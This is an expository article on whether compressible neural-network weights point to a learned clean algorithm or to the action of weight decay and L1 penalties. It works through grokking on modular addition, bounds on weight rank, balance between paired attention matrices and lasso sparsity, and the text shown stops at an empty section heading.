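# Weight decay and sparsity penalties as causes of compressible weights in networks that have learned no clean algorithm

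## What does it mean for weights to be compressible, and why might that suggest a clean algorithm?

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called weights, most of which sit in matrices. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels in a training set. After training, the weights often hold much less information than their number suggests. Engineers can delete most of them (pruning) or store each one in fewer bits (quantisation), and the network still works nearly as well. In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of five image classifiers from 32 bits to between one and eight, and found no large drop in accuracy as long as four to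 six bits remained.

A network's weights are compressible to the extent that one can give them fewer bits, more zeros, a lower rank or a smaller norm without changing what the network does. Some researchers think that a network whose weights compress well has probably learned a clean algorithm, meaning a short procedure that one can read from the weights and that accounts for the network's outputs. But many training recipes include a term that pushes weights towards zero whether or not there is anything to learn.

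### Penalties, memorisation and grokking

The commonest such term is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each training step. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight a little way down the slope of the loss $L$. With a step size $\eta$ and a decay strength $\lambda$, the update for a weight $w$ becomes

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

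Under plain SGD, adding the L2 penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum w^2$ to the loss gives the same update as weight decay, because the slope of the penalty with respect to each weight is $\lambda w$. The two differ under AdamW, the optimiser in many grokking experiments, which rescales the loss gradient separately for each weight but does not rescale the weight decay step.

Like weight decay, an L1 penalty adds a term to the loss that doesn't depend on the labels, in this case $\mu\sum|w|$. The L1 penalty pushes a weight toward zero with the same strength however small the weight is, so it can make weights exactly zero, whereas the push from weight decay weakens as the weight shrinks.

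Memorisation means fitting the training examples one by one, without learning a rule that carries over to unseen examples. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) characterises a memorising system as one whose description grows with the size of the dataset rather than the complexity of the regularities behind it. A lookup table is a clear example. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* that a table of every answer removes all uncertainty about the data but takes as many bits to store as it saves. To be sure that a network has only memorised, experimenters train it on labels drawn or shuffled at random, so that there is no rule to learn.

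In grokking, a network fits its training set early but starts to generalise (to answer correctly on inputs outside the training set) only much later. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small networks trained on arithmetic. Such tasks have few enough possible inputs to list them all, and the training fraction is the share of them used for training.

### Four measures that can disagree

Take a weight matrix $W$ with $N$ entries $w_{ij}$. Its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the factors by which it stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of them that are not zero. Four measures of compressibility recur in the literature:

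- The L2 norm, $\|W\| = \sqrt{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}^2}$.
- The share of zero weights, $\#\{w_{ij}=0\}/N$.
- The effective rank, $\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$ with $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$.
- The description length in bits, $K(W) = \min\{\text{length}(q) : \text{program } q \text{ prints } W\}$.

Papers compute effective rank differently. The sum in the exponent is the entropy of the normalised singular values. DeMoss and colleagues keep the exponential, so ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, leaves out the exponential, so the same matrix scores 2.3. To compare layers, he divides this score by the rank, which gives 0.23. A hundred equal singular values would score 0.046 on that last scale, although they are just as evenly spread. The divided form is therefore safer for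 following one layer over time than for comparing layers of different sizes. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) mentions another variant, which squares the singular values first.

Description length is the most general of the four and the hardest to measure. No algorithm computes $K$ for every input, though the size of any compressed file plus its decompressor gives an upper bound. On raw weights that bound is nearly useless, since most of the bits hold noise from the random start and the random order of training. When DeMoss and colleagues ran the file compressor bzip2 directly on the weights, the file size barely changed during training. They then tried removing detail before compressing. They replaced each matrix with one of lower rank where that saved space, rounded the numbers, and accepted the result only if the loss changed by less than a tolerance $\epsilon$. This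 gave compression ratios 30 to 40 times better than the naive approach. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, similarly define compressibility as the amount of compression a network can take before its loss rises by $\epsilon$. In practice, then, compressing a network "without changing what the network does" means keeping its loss within some tolerance on some dataset.

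Three small matrices show how far the measures can part company:

$$A=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad C=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute values | 8 | 4 | 8 |
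| Share of zeros | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Effective rank | 1 | 4 | 4 |

$A$ has the lowest possible rank and no zeros, while $B$ has full rank and is mostly zeros. The L2 penalty is the same for all three matrices, but the L1 penalty is half as large for $B$ as for the others. $C$ looks incompressible if we only consider zeros and rank, but a short recipe can produce it and much larger matrices of the same kind. The recipe starts with a single 1 and repeatedly doubles the matrix's width and height by combining three copies of it with one copy whose signs are flipped. If we replace the signs in a large matrix of this kind with coin tosses, the norm and the share of zeros stay the same, but the description grows from a short program to one bit for every entry. The random matrix is nevertheless slightly simpler as measured by effective rank, because entropy is highest when all singular values are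 equal, as they are in $C$, and coin tosses make them unequal.

The norm has another weakness. Many networks use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any $\alpha>0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z)=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. One can therefore multiply everything that enters a hidden unit by $\alpha$, bias included, and divide everything that leaves it by $\alpha$:

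$$\tfrac{v}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha u x+\alpha b) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ux+b).$$

With $u=v=1$ and no bias, the squared norm is 2. Rescaling with $\alpha=10$ raises it to 100.01 without changing the function. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states the rule with a separate $\alpha$ for every hidden unit, and *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves it for feedforward ReLU networks of any depth without normalisation layers. You can also scale a whole layer up and the next one down, a trick that *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) credits to Dinh and colleagues.

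Scaling a whole layer doesn't change its zeros or its effective rank. Scaling single units doesn't change the zeros or the exact rank, but it can change the effective rank a lot. If $B$ holds the weights into four hidden units and one unit is scaled by $\alpha=100$, the effective rank of that layer drops from 4 to about 1.2, but the network still computes the same function. So the effective rank can fall without the function becoming simpler.

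### Addition modulo 113

Much of the evidence comes from one small task, which is to add two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113 (for 100 and 50, the answer is 37). In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on this task. An embedding matrix turns each number into a vector of length 128, four attention heads combine the two vectors, a layer of 512 ReLU units (the MLP) processes the result, and a final matrix produces a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. They trained the network on 30% of the $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible pairs, or about 3,830, using the AdamW optimiser with a strong weight decay of 1. The network fitted its training pairs early on, and after around 10,000 passes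 through them its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

What it had learned by then was the Fourier algorithm, which treats addition as rotation around a circle. For a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the embedding supplies the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. Call these two angles $\theta$ and $\varphi$. The attention and MLP layers multiply their sines and cosines to get the sine and cosine of the sum:

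$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi,$$
$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi.$$

For each candidate answer $c$, which has its own angle $\psi = w_k c$, the output matrices then compute

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi-\psi) = \cos(\theta+\varphi)\,\cos\psi + \sin(\theta+\varphi)\,\sin\psi,$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when $c$ is the right answer. A single frequency would separate the answers badly, because the runner-up scores 0.998. The network adds up several, and their peaks coincide only at the right $c$.

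Nanda and colleagues found that the network uses five frequencies, $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$. The product of the output matrices, which maps the 512 MLP units to the 113 logits, has 57,856 entries. Ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, approximate it with an error below 0.55% of its norm. This approximation needs only ten lists of 512 numbers and the five values of $k$, about a tenth as many numbers as the original. Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network relies on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, and removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

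This structure is compressible, but counting zeros in the weights would not reveal it. A cosine wave at one of these frequencies, sampled at the whole numbers from 0 to 112, is never zero. The zeros appear only after a Fourier transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of waves. Nanda and colleagues measured how strongly a weight matrix concentrates on a few frequencies using the Gini coefficient, a number from 0 to 1 for how unevenly a quantity is spread. It rose sharply when the network began to generalise. The measure is useful only if one already knows, or guesses, which waves to look for.

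### The inference and its rival

Compressible weights might suggest a clean algorithm because a rule can be much shorter than the list of answers it produces. A program that prints the whole addition table modulo 113 takes only a few hundred bits. Random labels for the 3,830 training pairs take $3{,}830\times\log_2 113$, or about 26,000 bits, and can't be compressed further. Weights that hold the rule should therefore compress further than weights that hold a list of random labels. Urdshals and colleagues similarly say that a network uses a relatively large fraction of its weights when it memorises, but few when it finds a general solution.

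So far, the argument is that learning a rule makes a network compressible. People who inspect a trained network want to infer a rule from compressibility, which also requires that networks without a rule compress badly. The transformer above gives some reason to doubt this. It has roughly 226,000 weights, or about 7 million bits at 32 bits each. A network of that size that stored 26,000 bits of random labels as efficiently as possible could shrink to less than 1% of its raw size. Practical compressors get nowhere near such limits, and DeMoss and colleagues report that even their best-compressed networks stayed too large for their formula to give a meaningful guarantee on test error. Still, a high compression ratio alone does not rule out memorisation.

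Grokking experiments seem to support the link between compressible weights and a clean algorithm, since they compare the same network before and after it finds the rule. DeMoss and colleagues saw description length rise while their networks memorised and fall as they generalised. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) reports that a different complexity measure fell between memorisation and generalisation. But DeMoss and colleagues trained their networks with weight decay, in some runs together with noise and a direct penalty on effective rank, and the networks in *Grokking as Compression* had a weight decay of 0.2. These penalties might have compressed the weights even without a clean algorithm. Yunis found that stronger weight decay lowers effective rank (unexponentiated, divided by the rank) in image, speech and language networks, regardless of architecture.

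How well weight decay explains compressible weights depends on how compressibility is measured. Weight decay directly penalizes the norm of the weights, but its effect on description length is much less certain. At a fixed precision, halving the range of a weight saves one bit, and DeMoss and colleagues observed that networks with small weights can still store a good deal of information in the weights' fine detail.

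It helps to have names for the two things that may be present in the same matrix. Penalty-imposed structure is the low norm, the zeros or the low rank that the penalty would produce even if the labels held no rule. Algorithmic structure is regularity that is there because the network carries out a rule. To separate them one has to vary the labels and the penalty independently, which gives four cases:

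| | With a penalty | Without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Labels follow a rule | Weights compress on either explanation | Weights compress only if the rule is a cause |
| Random labels | Weights compress only if the penalty is a cause | Weights compress on neither explanation |

Both causes may operate at once, and a comparison along one edge of the table cannot show how much each contributes. Yunis compared true with random labels and found a higher effective rank in the middle layers under random ones. This supports the inference but doesn't show how much of the low rank under true labels came from the penalty. DeMoss and colleagues compared regularised with unregularised networks on labels that follow a rule, but the unregularised networks never generalised, so they lacked both the penalty and the learned rule. The top right-hand case needs a network that has learned the rule without a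 penalty, and training on rule-following labels does not guarantee one.

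## How does weight decay make weights small and low-rank whatever the labels are?

The labels affect the weight decay update, $w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta g$, only through $g$, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight. While $g$ is zero, $t$ steps shrink the weight to $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ times its starting value. With $\eta\lambda = 0.001$, the weight halves about every 693 steps, and less than 0.005% of it remains after 10,000 steps.

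### Fading and equilibrium

Some weights get no gradient from the loss, whatever the labels are. In the first layer, the gradient for the weight from input $x_j$ to hidden unit $i$ is $\delta_i x_j$, where $\delta_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that unit's total input. Different labels would change $\delta_i$ but not $x_j$. If pixel $j$ is black (zero) in every training image, weight decay shrinks all the weights leading from it toward zero. It also shrinks any pattern of weights across the pixels that is perpendicular to every training image.

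This fading is useful in model merging, where one adds the weights of two networks to get a single network that does both jobs. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2026), in *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of ReLU networks on tasks whose inputs were perpendicular to each other, then summed their weight matrices. Normally, what remains of one network's random starting weights would disturb the other's outputs. But with a step size of 1 and $\lambda = 0.0001$, 100,000 training steps cut the unused part of the first layer to about 0.005% of its original size, and the summed network did nearly as well on each task as the network trained for that task alone. With weaker decay, the summed network did substantially worse than the single-task networks.

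Where the gradient is not zero, a weight comes to rest when the two pushes cancel, at $g = -\lambda w$. The step size drops out. Suppose the loss near its minimum $w^*$ is $\frac{h}{2}(w-w^*)^2$, where $h$ says how sharply it curves. Then the weight comes to rest at

$$w = \frac{h}{h+\lambda}\,w^*.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, a weight with $h = 1$ ends at 99% of $w^*$, and a weight with $h = 0.0001$ ends at 1%. In a linear model with one input and a squared-error loss, $h$ is the average squared input and the labels affect only $w^*$, so the penalty shrinks the weight by the same fraction whether the labels are true or random. In a deep network, $h$ also depends on the other weights, which depend on the labels.

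AdamW has a different resting point, because it divides each gradient by roughly its own recent size. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, derive it for a training run that converges. The rescaled gradient is always below 1 in size, so no weight at rest can exceed $1/\lambda$ in size. Nanda and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for modular addition, which makes the limit 1. Weights far below the limit rest where a plain L2 penalty would put them, with a strength of $\lambda$ times the tiny constant AdamW adds to avoid dividing by zero. The derivation assumes the gradient stops fluctuating, which random batches of examples usually prevent.

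Weight decay lowers a layer's effective rank only if the gradient keeps restoring the weights in some directions while the rest shrink. Scaling the whole layer down leaves its effective rank unchanged.

### A rank bound that doesn't use the labels

Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, showed that the gradient can renew only a limited number of directions at a time. Take one layer with weight matrix $W$ and let $f$ be the vector that enters it for some training example, so that the layer computes $Wf$. By the chain rule, the gradient of that example's loss $\ell$ is

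$$\nabla_W\,\ell = \delta f^\top,$$

where $\delta$ lists the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Every column of this matrix is a multiple of $\delta$, so its rank is at most 1. The label helps to determine $\delta$, but the rank is at most 1 for any $\delta$.

SGD averages the gradients of a batch of $B$ examples into a matrix $G$. If a layer processes $m$ pieces of each example, such as the patches of an image or the words of a text, $G$ has rank at most $mB$. In a fully connected layer, $m=1$, so the rank is at most $B$.

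Galanti and colleagues write $\mu$ for the step size, and their penalty is $\lambda\|W\|^2$ without the usual factor of one half, so each step multiplies the old weights by $1-2\mu\lambda$:

$$W_{t+1} = (1-2\mu\lambda)\,W_t - \mu G_t.$$

Applying this $n$ times in a row gives

$$W_T = (1-2\mu\lambda)^n\, W_{T-n} \;-\; \mu\sum_{j=1}^{n}(1-2\mu\lambda)^{j-1}G_{T-j}.$$

The sum contains $n$ matrices of rank at most $mB$, so its own rank is at most $mBn$. The rest of $W_T$ is whatever survives from $n$ steps earlier. Relative to the current norm, $W_T$ therefore lies within

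$$(1-2\mu\lambda)^n\,\frac{\|W_{T-n}\|}{\|W_T\|}$$

of a matrix of rank $mBn$. Now choose $n = \ln(2/\epsilon)/(2\mu\lambda)$, which makes the first factor at most $\epsilon/2$. As long as the norm has not more than halved over those $n$ steps, the second factor is at most 2. The normalised matrix is then within $\epsilon$ of a matrix of rank

$$r = \frac{mB\ln(2/\epsilon)}{2\mu\lambda}.$$

The argument doesn't use the labels, the shape of the data or the width of the layer. *the secret low rank bias of regularized sgd* (2026), a walk-through of the proof, describes the layer as a sliding window of recent low-rank updates. It also notes that the argument doesn't imply that every trained layer is exactly low-rank.

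How much the bound rules out depends on the settings. Galanti and colleagues illustrate it with a fully connected network that has two hidden layers of 10,000 units each, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with $B=6$, $\mu=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.008$. For $\epsilon=0.3$ the window is about 1,190 steps long and the bound is about 7,100, below the width of 10,000. An error of 0.3 is large, since in the L2 norm it leaves up to 9% of the squared weights unexplained. At $\epsilon=0.1$ the bound is about 11,200, which exceeds the width and so rules nothing out. Even at $\epsilon=0.3$ the bound is informative only for the matrix between the two hidden layers, because a CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers and the first layer's rank cannot exceed that.

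With the more ordinary settings $B=128$, $\mu=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, and $\epsilon$ again at 0.3, the bound is about 2.4 million. No layer in such a network has a rank anywhere near that, so the bound rules out nothing. *Neural Rank Collapse* similarly criticizes the bound for becoming trivial once the batch size is comparable with the number of parameters, but here it is already trivial at a batch size of only 128. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori object that low-rank updates can still add up to a high-rank matrix if they point in different directions. The bound allows for this by adding up the ranks of all the updates in the window, which is why it is so loose.

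The proof also assumes that the ratio $\|W_{T-1}\|/\|W_T\|$ tends to 1 as training goes on. This holds if the norm settles at any value other than zero. It fails if the gradient vanishes and weight decay alone shrinks the matrix, because the old weights then shrink no faster than the whole matrix and never become a negligible part of it. Yunis observed that too much weight decay makes the norm collapse. Galanti and colleagues found that the ratio of each layer's norms at the end of successive epochs (passes through the training set) converged to 1 in two image classifiers.

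### Measured ranks and the labels behind them

In their main experiments, Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 and varied one setting at a time. They measured rank as the number of singular values above a small fraction of the largest, 0.1% by default. The average rank across layers fell when they used smaller batches, larger steps or stronger weight decay, as the formula predicts. Without weight decay, batch size and step size had little effect on rank. They found the same pattern in fully connected networks, another convolutional network and a small transformer for images, and repeated the step-size experiment on three other image datasets.

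The trends fit the formula, but the bound is far too loose to explain them. In one ResNet-18 series, with $\mu=0.005$ and $\lambda=0.006$, even a batch size of 1 would give a bound above 30,000 for $\epsilon=0.3$, but the network's widest layers have only 512 rows. The theorem also assumes a constant step size, whereas the experiments cut it three times during training. Each cut lengthens the window and raises the bound.

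Every experiment they report used the datasets' own labels, so only the proof supports the claim that the effect doesn't depend on labels. The proof is informative only when batches are small, decay is strong and layers are very wide. The experiments do weaken the case for linking low rank to generalisation. *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* (Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, describes the effect of the low-rank bias on test performance as noticeable but marginal.

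### When two weight matrices are multiplied

Weight decay can also lower rank without small batches, if the network multiplies two weight matrices directly. The simplest case is a product of two numbers, $w=ab$. Since $(|a|-|b|)^2\ge 0$,

$$\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)\;\ge\;|ab|,$$

and the two sides are equal when $|a|=|b|$. The cheapest way to produce a given $w$ therefore costs $|w|$ and not something proportional to $w^2$. An L2 penalty on the factors acts as an L1 penalty on their product.

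For matrices, the nuclear norm takes the place of the absolute value. It is the sum of the singular values, $\|W\|_*=\sum_i\sigma_i$. If $W=AB^\top$, then

$$\tfrac12\left(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2\right)\;\ge\;\|AB^\top\|_*,$$

and the two sides are equal when $A^\top A = B^\top B$, a condition known as balance. Just as an L1 penalty can make weights exactly zero, a nuclear-norm penalty can make singular values exactly zero.

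Kobayashi and colleagues show that weight decay brings about this balance for any differentiable loss. Let $-G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $AB^\top$. At a resting point of the penalised loss,

$$\lambda A = GB \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda B = G^\top A.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $A^\top$ from the left, and the transpose of the second by $B$ from the right, gives two equations with $A^\top GB$ on the right-hand side, so $A^\top A = B^\top B$. This holds whatever the labels are, because they affect only $G$, which cancels.

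When the training steps are very small, the imbalance $A^\top A-B^\top B$ decays exponentially at a rate that depends only on the weight decay $\lambda$ and the step size $\eta$. With $\eta\lambda=0.001$, it would halve about every 347 steps. Long before training converges, the factors can therefore be nearly balanced, and the penalty can act as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. The proof requires the norms of $A$ and $B$ to stay bounded.

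They then solve a case exactly. A linear network computes $AB^\top x$, and the inputs are whitened, which means rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and equally strong. Without a penalty, the network's product matrix would learn the singular values $s_i$ of the correlations between inputs and targets. With an L2 penalty on both factors, and enough hidden units, each singular value becomes $\max(s_i-\lambda,\,0)$. If a single matrix $W$ replaces the product, each becomes $s_i/(1+\lambda)$, and none reaches zero. For five singular values from 0.2 to 1 and $\lambda=0.5$, this gives:

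| | Singular values | Effective rank (exponentiated) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 4.4 |
| One matrix with a penalty | 0.13, 0.27, 0.40, 0.53, 0.67 | 4.4 |
| Two factors with a penalty | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 2.6 |

Both penalised networks have smaller weights, but the penalty has lowered the rank of only the factorised one. The number of singular values that remain nonzero does depend on the labels, because the labels determine the $s_i$. Random labels correlate more weakly with the inputs than labels of the same size that follow a linear rule, at least when there are many more examples than input dimensions. The same penalty would then remove more singular values under random labels. But a linear network of this kind could not fit random labels with that many examples, so its low rank would not be a case of compressible memorisation.

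### Attention layers

Transformers contain such products in every attention head. The product of the query and key matrices determines how much each position in a text draws on every other position. The product of the value and projection matrices determines what information passes between them. Kobayashi and colleagues trained several transformers with AdamW and varied the weight decay in the attention layers while holding it fixed elsewhere. They measured rank as the fraction of singular values, counted from the largest, needed to reach 95% of the total.

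Their smallest experiment used associative recall, in which the network sees 20 pairs of symbols, then the first symbol of one pair again, and has to produce the second. They replaced 5% of the labels with random ones. In a transformer with two attention layers, stronger weight decay lowered the rank of both products and moved the factors towards balance faster. The effect therefore survives some label noise, but 95% of the labels still followed the rule, so these runs cannot establish how low the rank would go in a network that only memorises.

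The rank also fell with stronger decay in an image transformer and in a language model with 125 million parameters. The language model's predictions changed little. With a decay of 0.25 in its other layers, its test perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) was 11.63 without decay in the attention layers, 11.52 with a decay of 0.1 and 11.58 with 0.25. Perplexity seemed to improve with a little rank reduction and then worsen with more.

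The penalty's effect on rank at the usual strength is less clear. Kobayashi and colleagues report that a decay of 0.1, common in large language models, noticeably lowers the rank compared with no decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) repeated the test in a more modern setup and found that the matrices stay close to full rank at 0.1. Raising the decay to 1 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product. Full rank here means the size of the attention head, which is usually much smaller than the size of the vectors the head reads. The architecture therefore makes such a product low-rank even without a penalty, so the head size is the right baseline for its rank.

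Kobayashi and colleagues also looked for the effect in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, a language model from Meta. The factors in its attention heads are almost balanced, and the two sides of the inequality above are nearly equal. Their theory predicts this, but it's weak evidence that weight decay was the cause. Two wide random matrices with entries of the same typical size are already close to balance before training. Without decay, plain gradient descent with very small steps keeps the imbalance constant, so the factors would have stayed close to balance anyway.

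### Networks at rest

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori study a whole network, rather than one pair of matrices, at a point where the loss gradient balances the decay. The condition is $\lambda\theta=-\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is all the weights together and $L$ is the loss without the penalty. The analysis does not involve batch size.

For linear networks of any depth with a single output, they prove that every weight matrix has rank 1. An example's gradient for layer $k$ is again a column times a row. In a linear network, the column depends only on the later layers, so it is the same vector $b_k$ for every example. If $a_{k,i}$ is what enters the layer for example $i$, the resting condition becomes

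$$W_k = b_k\Big(\sum_i r_i\, a_{k,i}\Big)^{\!\top},$$

where the numbers $r_i$ contain the labels and errors. However many examples there are, and whatever their labels, the sum is still one column times one row. With ten outputs, the same reasoning allows a rank of up to ten. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026), which also proves the nuclear-norm result for two-layer linear networks, reports that stronger weight decay makes the effective rank of the learned representation drop abruptly to the number of classes, in its case ten. Shuffling the labels would not change that number.

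ReLU networks escape this argument, because different examples switch on different hidden units and $b_k$ is no longer the same for all of them. For these networks Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori bound the stable rank, which they define as $\|W\|/\sigma_1$, the L2 norm divided by the largest singular value. (Other papers often square this ratio.) In a ReLU network with $K$ layers that separates two classes with the logistic loss, any resting point other than zero satisfies

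$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sigma_1(W_k)}{\|W_k\|}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\lambda}\;L(\theta)^{-\left(\frac14+\frac1{2K}\right)}.$$

The left side is the average of the inverse stable ranks, so a larger value means a lower rank. The labels appear only through the loss $L(\theta)$. With three layers, $\lambda=0.0005$ and a training loss of 0.001, the right side is about 0.4, which corresponds to a typical stable rank of at most 2.5. If the loss is near 1, the right side is only about 0.022, which allows a typical stable rank of 45, more than any matrix with fewer than 2,000 rows can have. At a given strength of weight decay, the guarantee is therefore strongest for networks that fit their training labels closely, whether by learning a rule or by memorising. The bound doesn't establish whether a network can reach such a low loss on random labels with that much decay.

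They also measured stable ranks in six pretrained language models and found values far smaller than the matrices' dimensions. Much of this gap comes from their definition, under which the stable rank of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix cannot exceed $\sqrt{4096}=64$ and is about 32 if the entries are independent random numbers.

A small experiment is more relevant to networks without a clean algorithm. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori drew 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions and labelled each by the sign of a sine wave that changes rapidly along one direction. They trained a network with two hidden layers of only 10 units each on these labels. As they increased the weight decay, the average inverse stable rank rose, even where the network misclassified many training points. So weight decay can lower the rank of a network that has failed to learn the rule behind its labels, although this network had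 not memorised the labels either.

Fitting labels that follow no rule may require higher-rank weights, in which case the loss gradient would work against the penalty. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) compared a direct penalty on the nuclear norm with L2 penalties on the same weights, using handwritten digits and the language model BERT. It replaced between 10% and 60% of the training labels at random. With the nuclear-norm penalty, the networks memorised fewer of the corrupted labels and were more accurate on clean test data. The penalty does not depend on the labels, but in these runs it seems to have interfered more with memorising the random labels than with learning the true ones.

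## How does a sparsity penalty produce zeros whatever the labels are?

Take a weight of 0.30 that gets no gradient from the loss. At each step, weight decay multiplies it by $1-\eta\lambda$, while an L1 penalty, $\mu\sum|w|$, subtracts the constant amount $\eta\mu$. With $\eta\lambda=0.001$ and $\eta\mu=0.0003$, both remove 0.0003 in the first step, but after that the two weights drift apart:

| Steps | With the L1 penalty | With weight decay |
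|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.15 | 0.182 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.110 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.000014 |

### Soft thresholding

The L1 column assumes that the weight stops at zero instead of overshooting. An optimiser can ensure this by taking an ordinary step on the loss and then applying soft thresholding:

$$w \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}(w)\,\max(|w|-\eta\mu,\;0).$$

Many training scripts add the L1 term to the loss. Each step then subtracts $\eta\mu\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and nothing stops the weight at zero. If $\eta\mu = 0.0003$, a weight that starts at 0.3001 reaches 0.0001 after 1,000 steps, jumps to −0.0002, and then alternates between those two values. Getting exact zeros requires picking a threshold and setting every weight with a smaller magnitude to zero.

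If the loss does push back, the weight can still end at exactly zero. Suppose again that the loss is $\frac h2(w-w^*)^2$. With an L1 penalty the weight comes to rest at

$$w=\mathrm{sign}(w^*)\,\max\!\left(|w^*|-\frac{\mu}{h},\;0\right).$$

Let $w^*=0.30$ and set both penalties to 0.01. For $h=1$, the L1 penalty leaves 0.29 and weight decay leaves 0.297. For $h=0.02$, the L1 penalty leaves 0 and weight decay leaves 0.20. In general, a weight can stay at zero under an L1 penalty as long as the loss there is no steeper than $\mu$. Weight decay has zero gradient at zero, so any slope in the loss moves the weight away. *Sparse Representer Theorems for Learning in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (2023) extends the contrast to infinitely many weights, where the L1 norm gives sparse solutions but the norms built from $|w|^p$ with $p>1$, including L2, cannot promote sparsity.

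### At most n nonzero weights

The labels affect the slope of the loss, so they help determine which weights end at zero. But in linear regression there is a limit on how many weights need to be nonzero, and it doesn't depend on the labels.

Consider a model with two weights and a single training example with inputs 2 and 1 and label $y$. Any weights with $2w_1+w_2=y$ fit it. The solution with the smallest L2 norm is $(0.4y,\ 0.2y)$, which uses both weights. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is $(0.5y,\ 0)$, and its second weight stays zero whatever the value of $y$.

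With $n$ examples, let $X$ be the matrix that has one row per example and one column per weight. L1-penalised regression, also known as the lasso, minimises

$$\tfrac12\|y-Xw\|^2+\mu\sum_j|w_j|.$$

There is always a solution with at most $n$ nonzero weights. Suppose a solution $w$ has more than $n$. Each nonzero weight has a column of $n$ numbers in $X$, and more than $n$ such columns are linearly dependent. So there is a nonzero vector $c$, with nonzero entries only where $w$ has them, for which $Xc=0$. Replacing $w$ by $w+tc$, for any number $t$, changes none of the model's predictions on the training examples, so the loss stays the same.

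As long as no weight changes sign, the penalty changes by

$$\mu\,t\sum_j \mathrm{sign}(w_j)\,c_j.$$

The sum must be zero, since otherwise a small step along $c$ in one direction would lower the penalty and $w$ would not be a solution. We can therefore move along $c$ without changing the loss or the penalty until one of the weights reaches zero, and repeat this until at most $n$ nonzero weights are left. The labels appear only in the loss, which stays constant throughout.

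Tibshirani (2012) gives an example of one such move in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*. For a problem with five examples and ten weights, two algorithms returned different solutions. The first had the nonzero weights −0.893, 0.620, 0.375 and 0.497. In the second, the same weights were −0.893, 0.869, 0.624 and 0. The fourth weight fell by 0.497 and the second and third each rose by 0.249, so the sum of absolute values is the same up to rounding. Tibshirani also shows that when the entries of $X$ come from a continuous distribution, the solution is unique with probability one and so has at most $n$ nonzero weights. The same holds for other strictly convex losses, including the logistic loss used for classification.

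A strong penalty produces zeros by stopping the model from fitting anything, but the limit of $n$ nonzero weights applies at any strength. Tibshirani proves that as the penalty goes to zero, the solution computed by a standard lasso algorithm approaches the best-fitting weights with the smallest L1 norm. If the model has at least as many weights as examples and no example's inputs are a linear combination of the others', these weights fit every label exactly. A linear model can therefore memorise $n$ random labels with at most $n$ nonzero weights.

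### From weights to neurons

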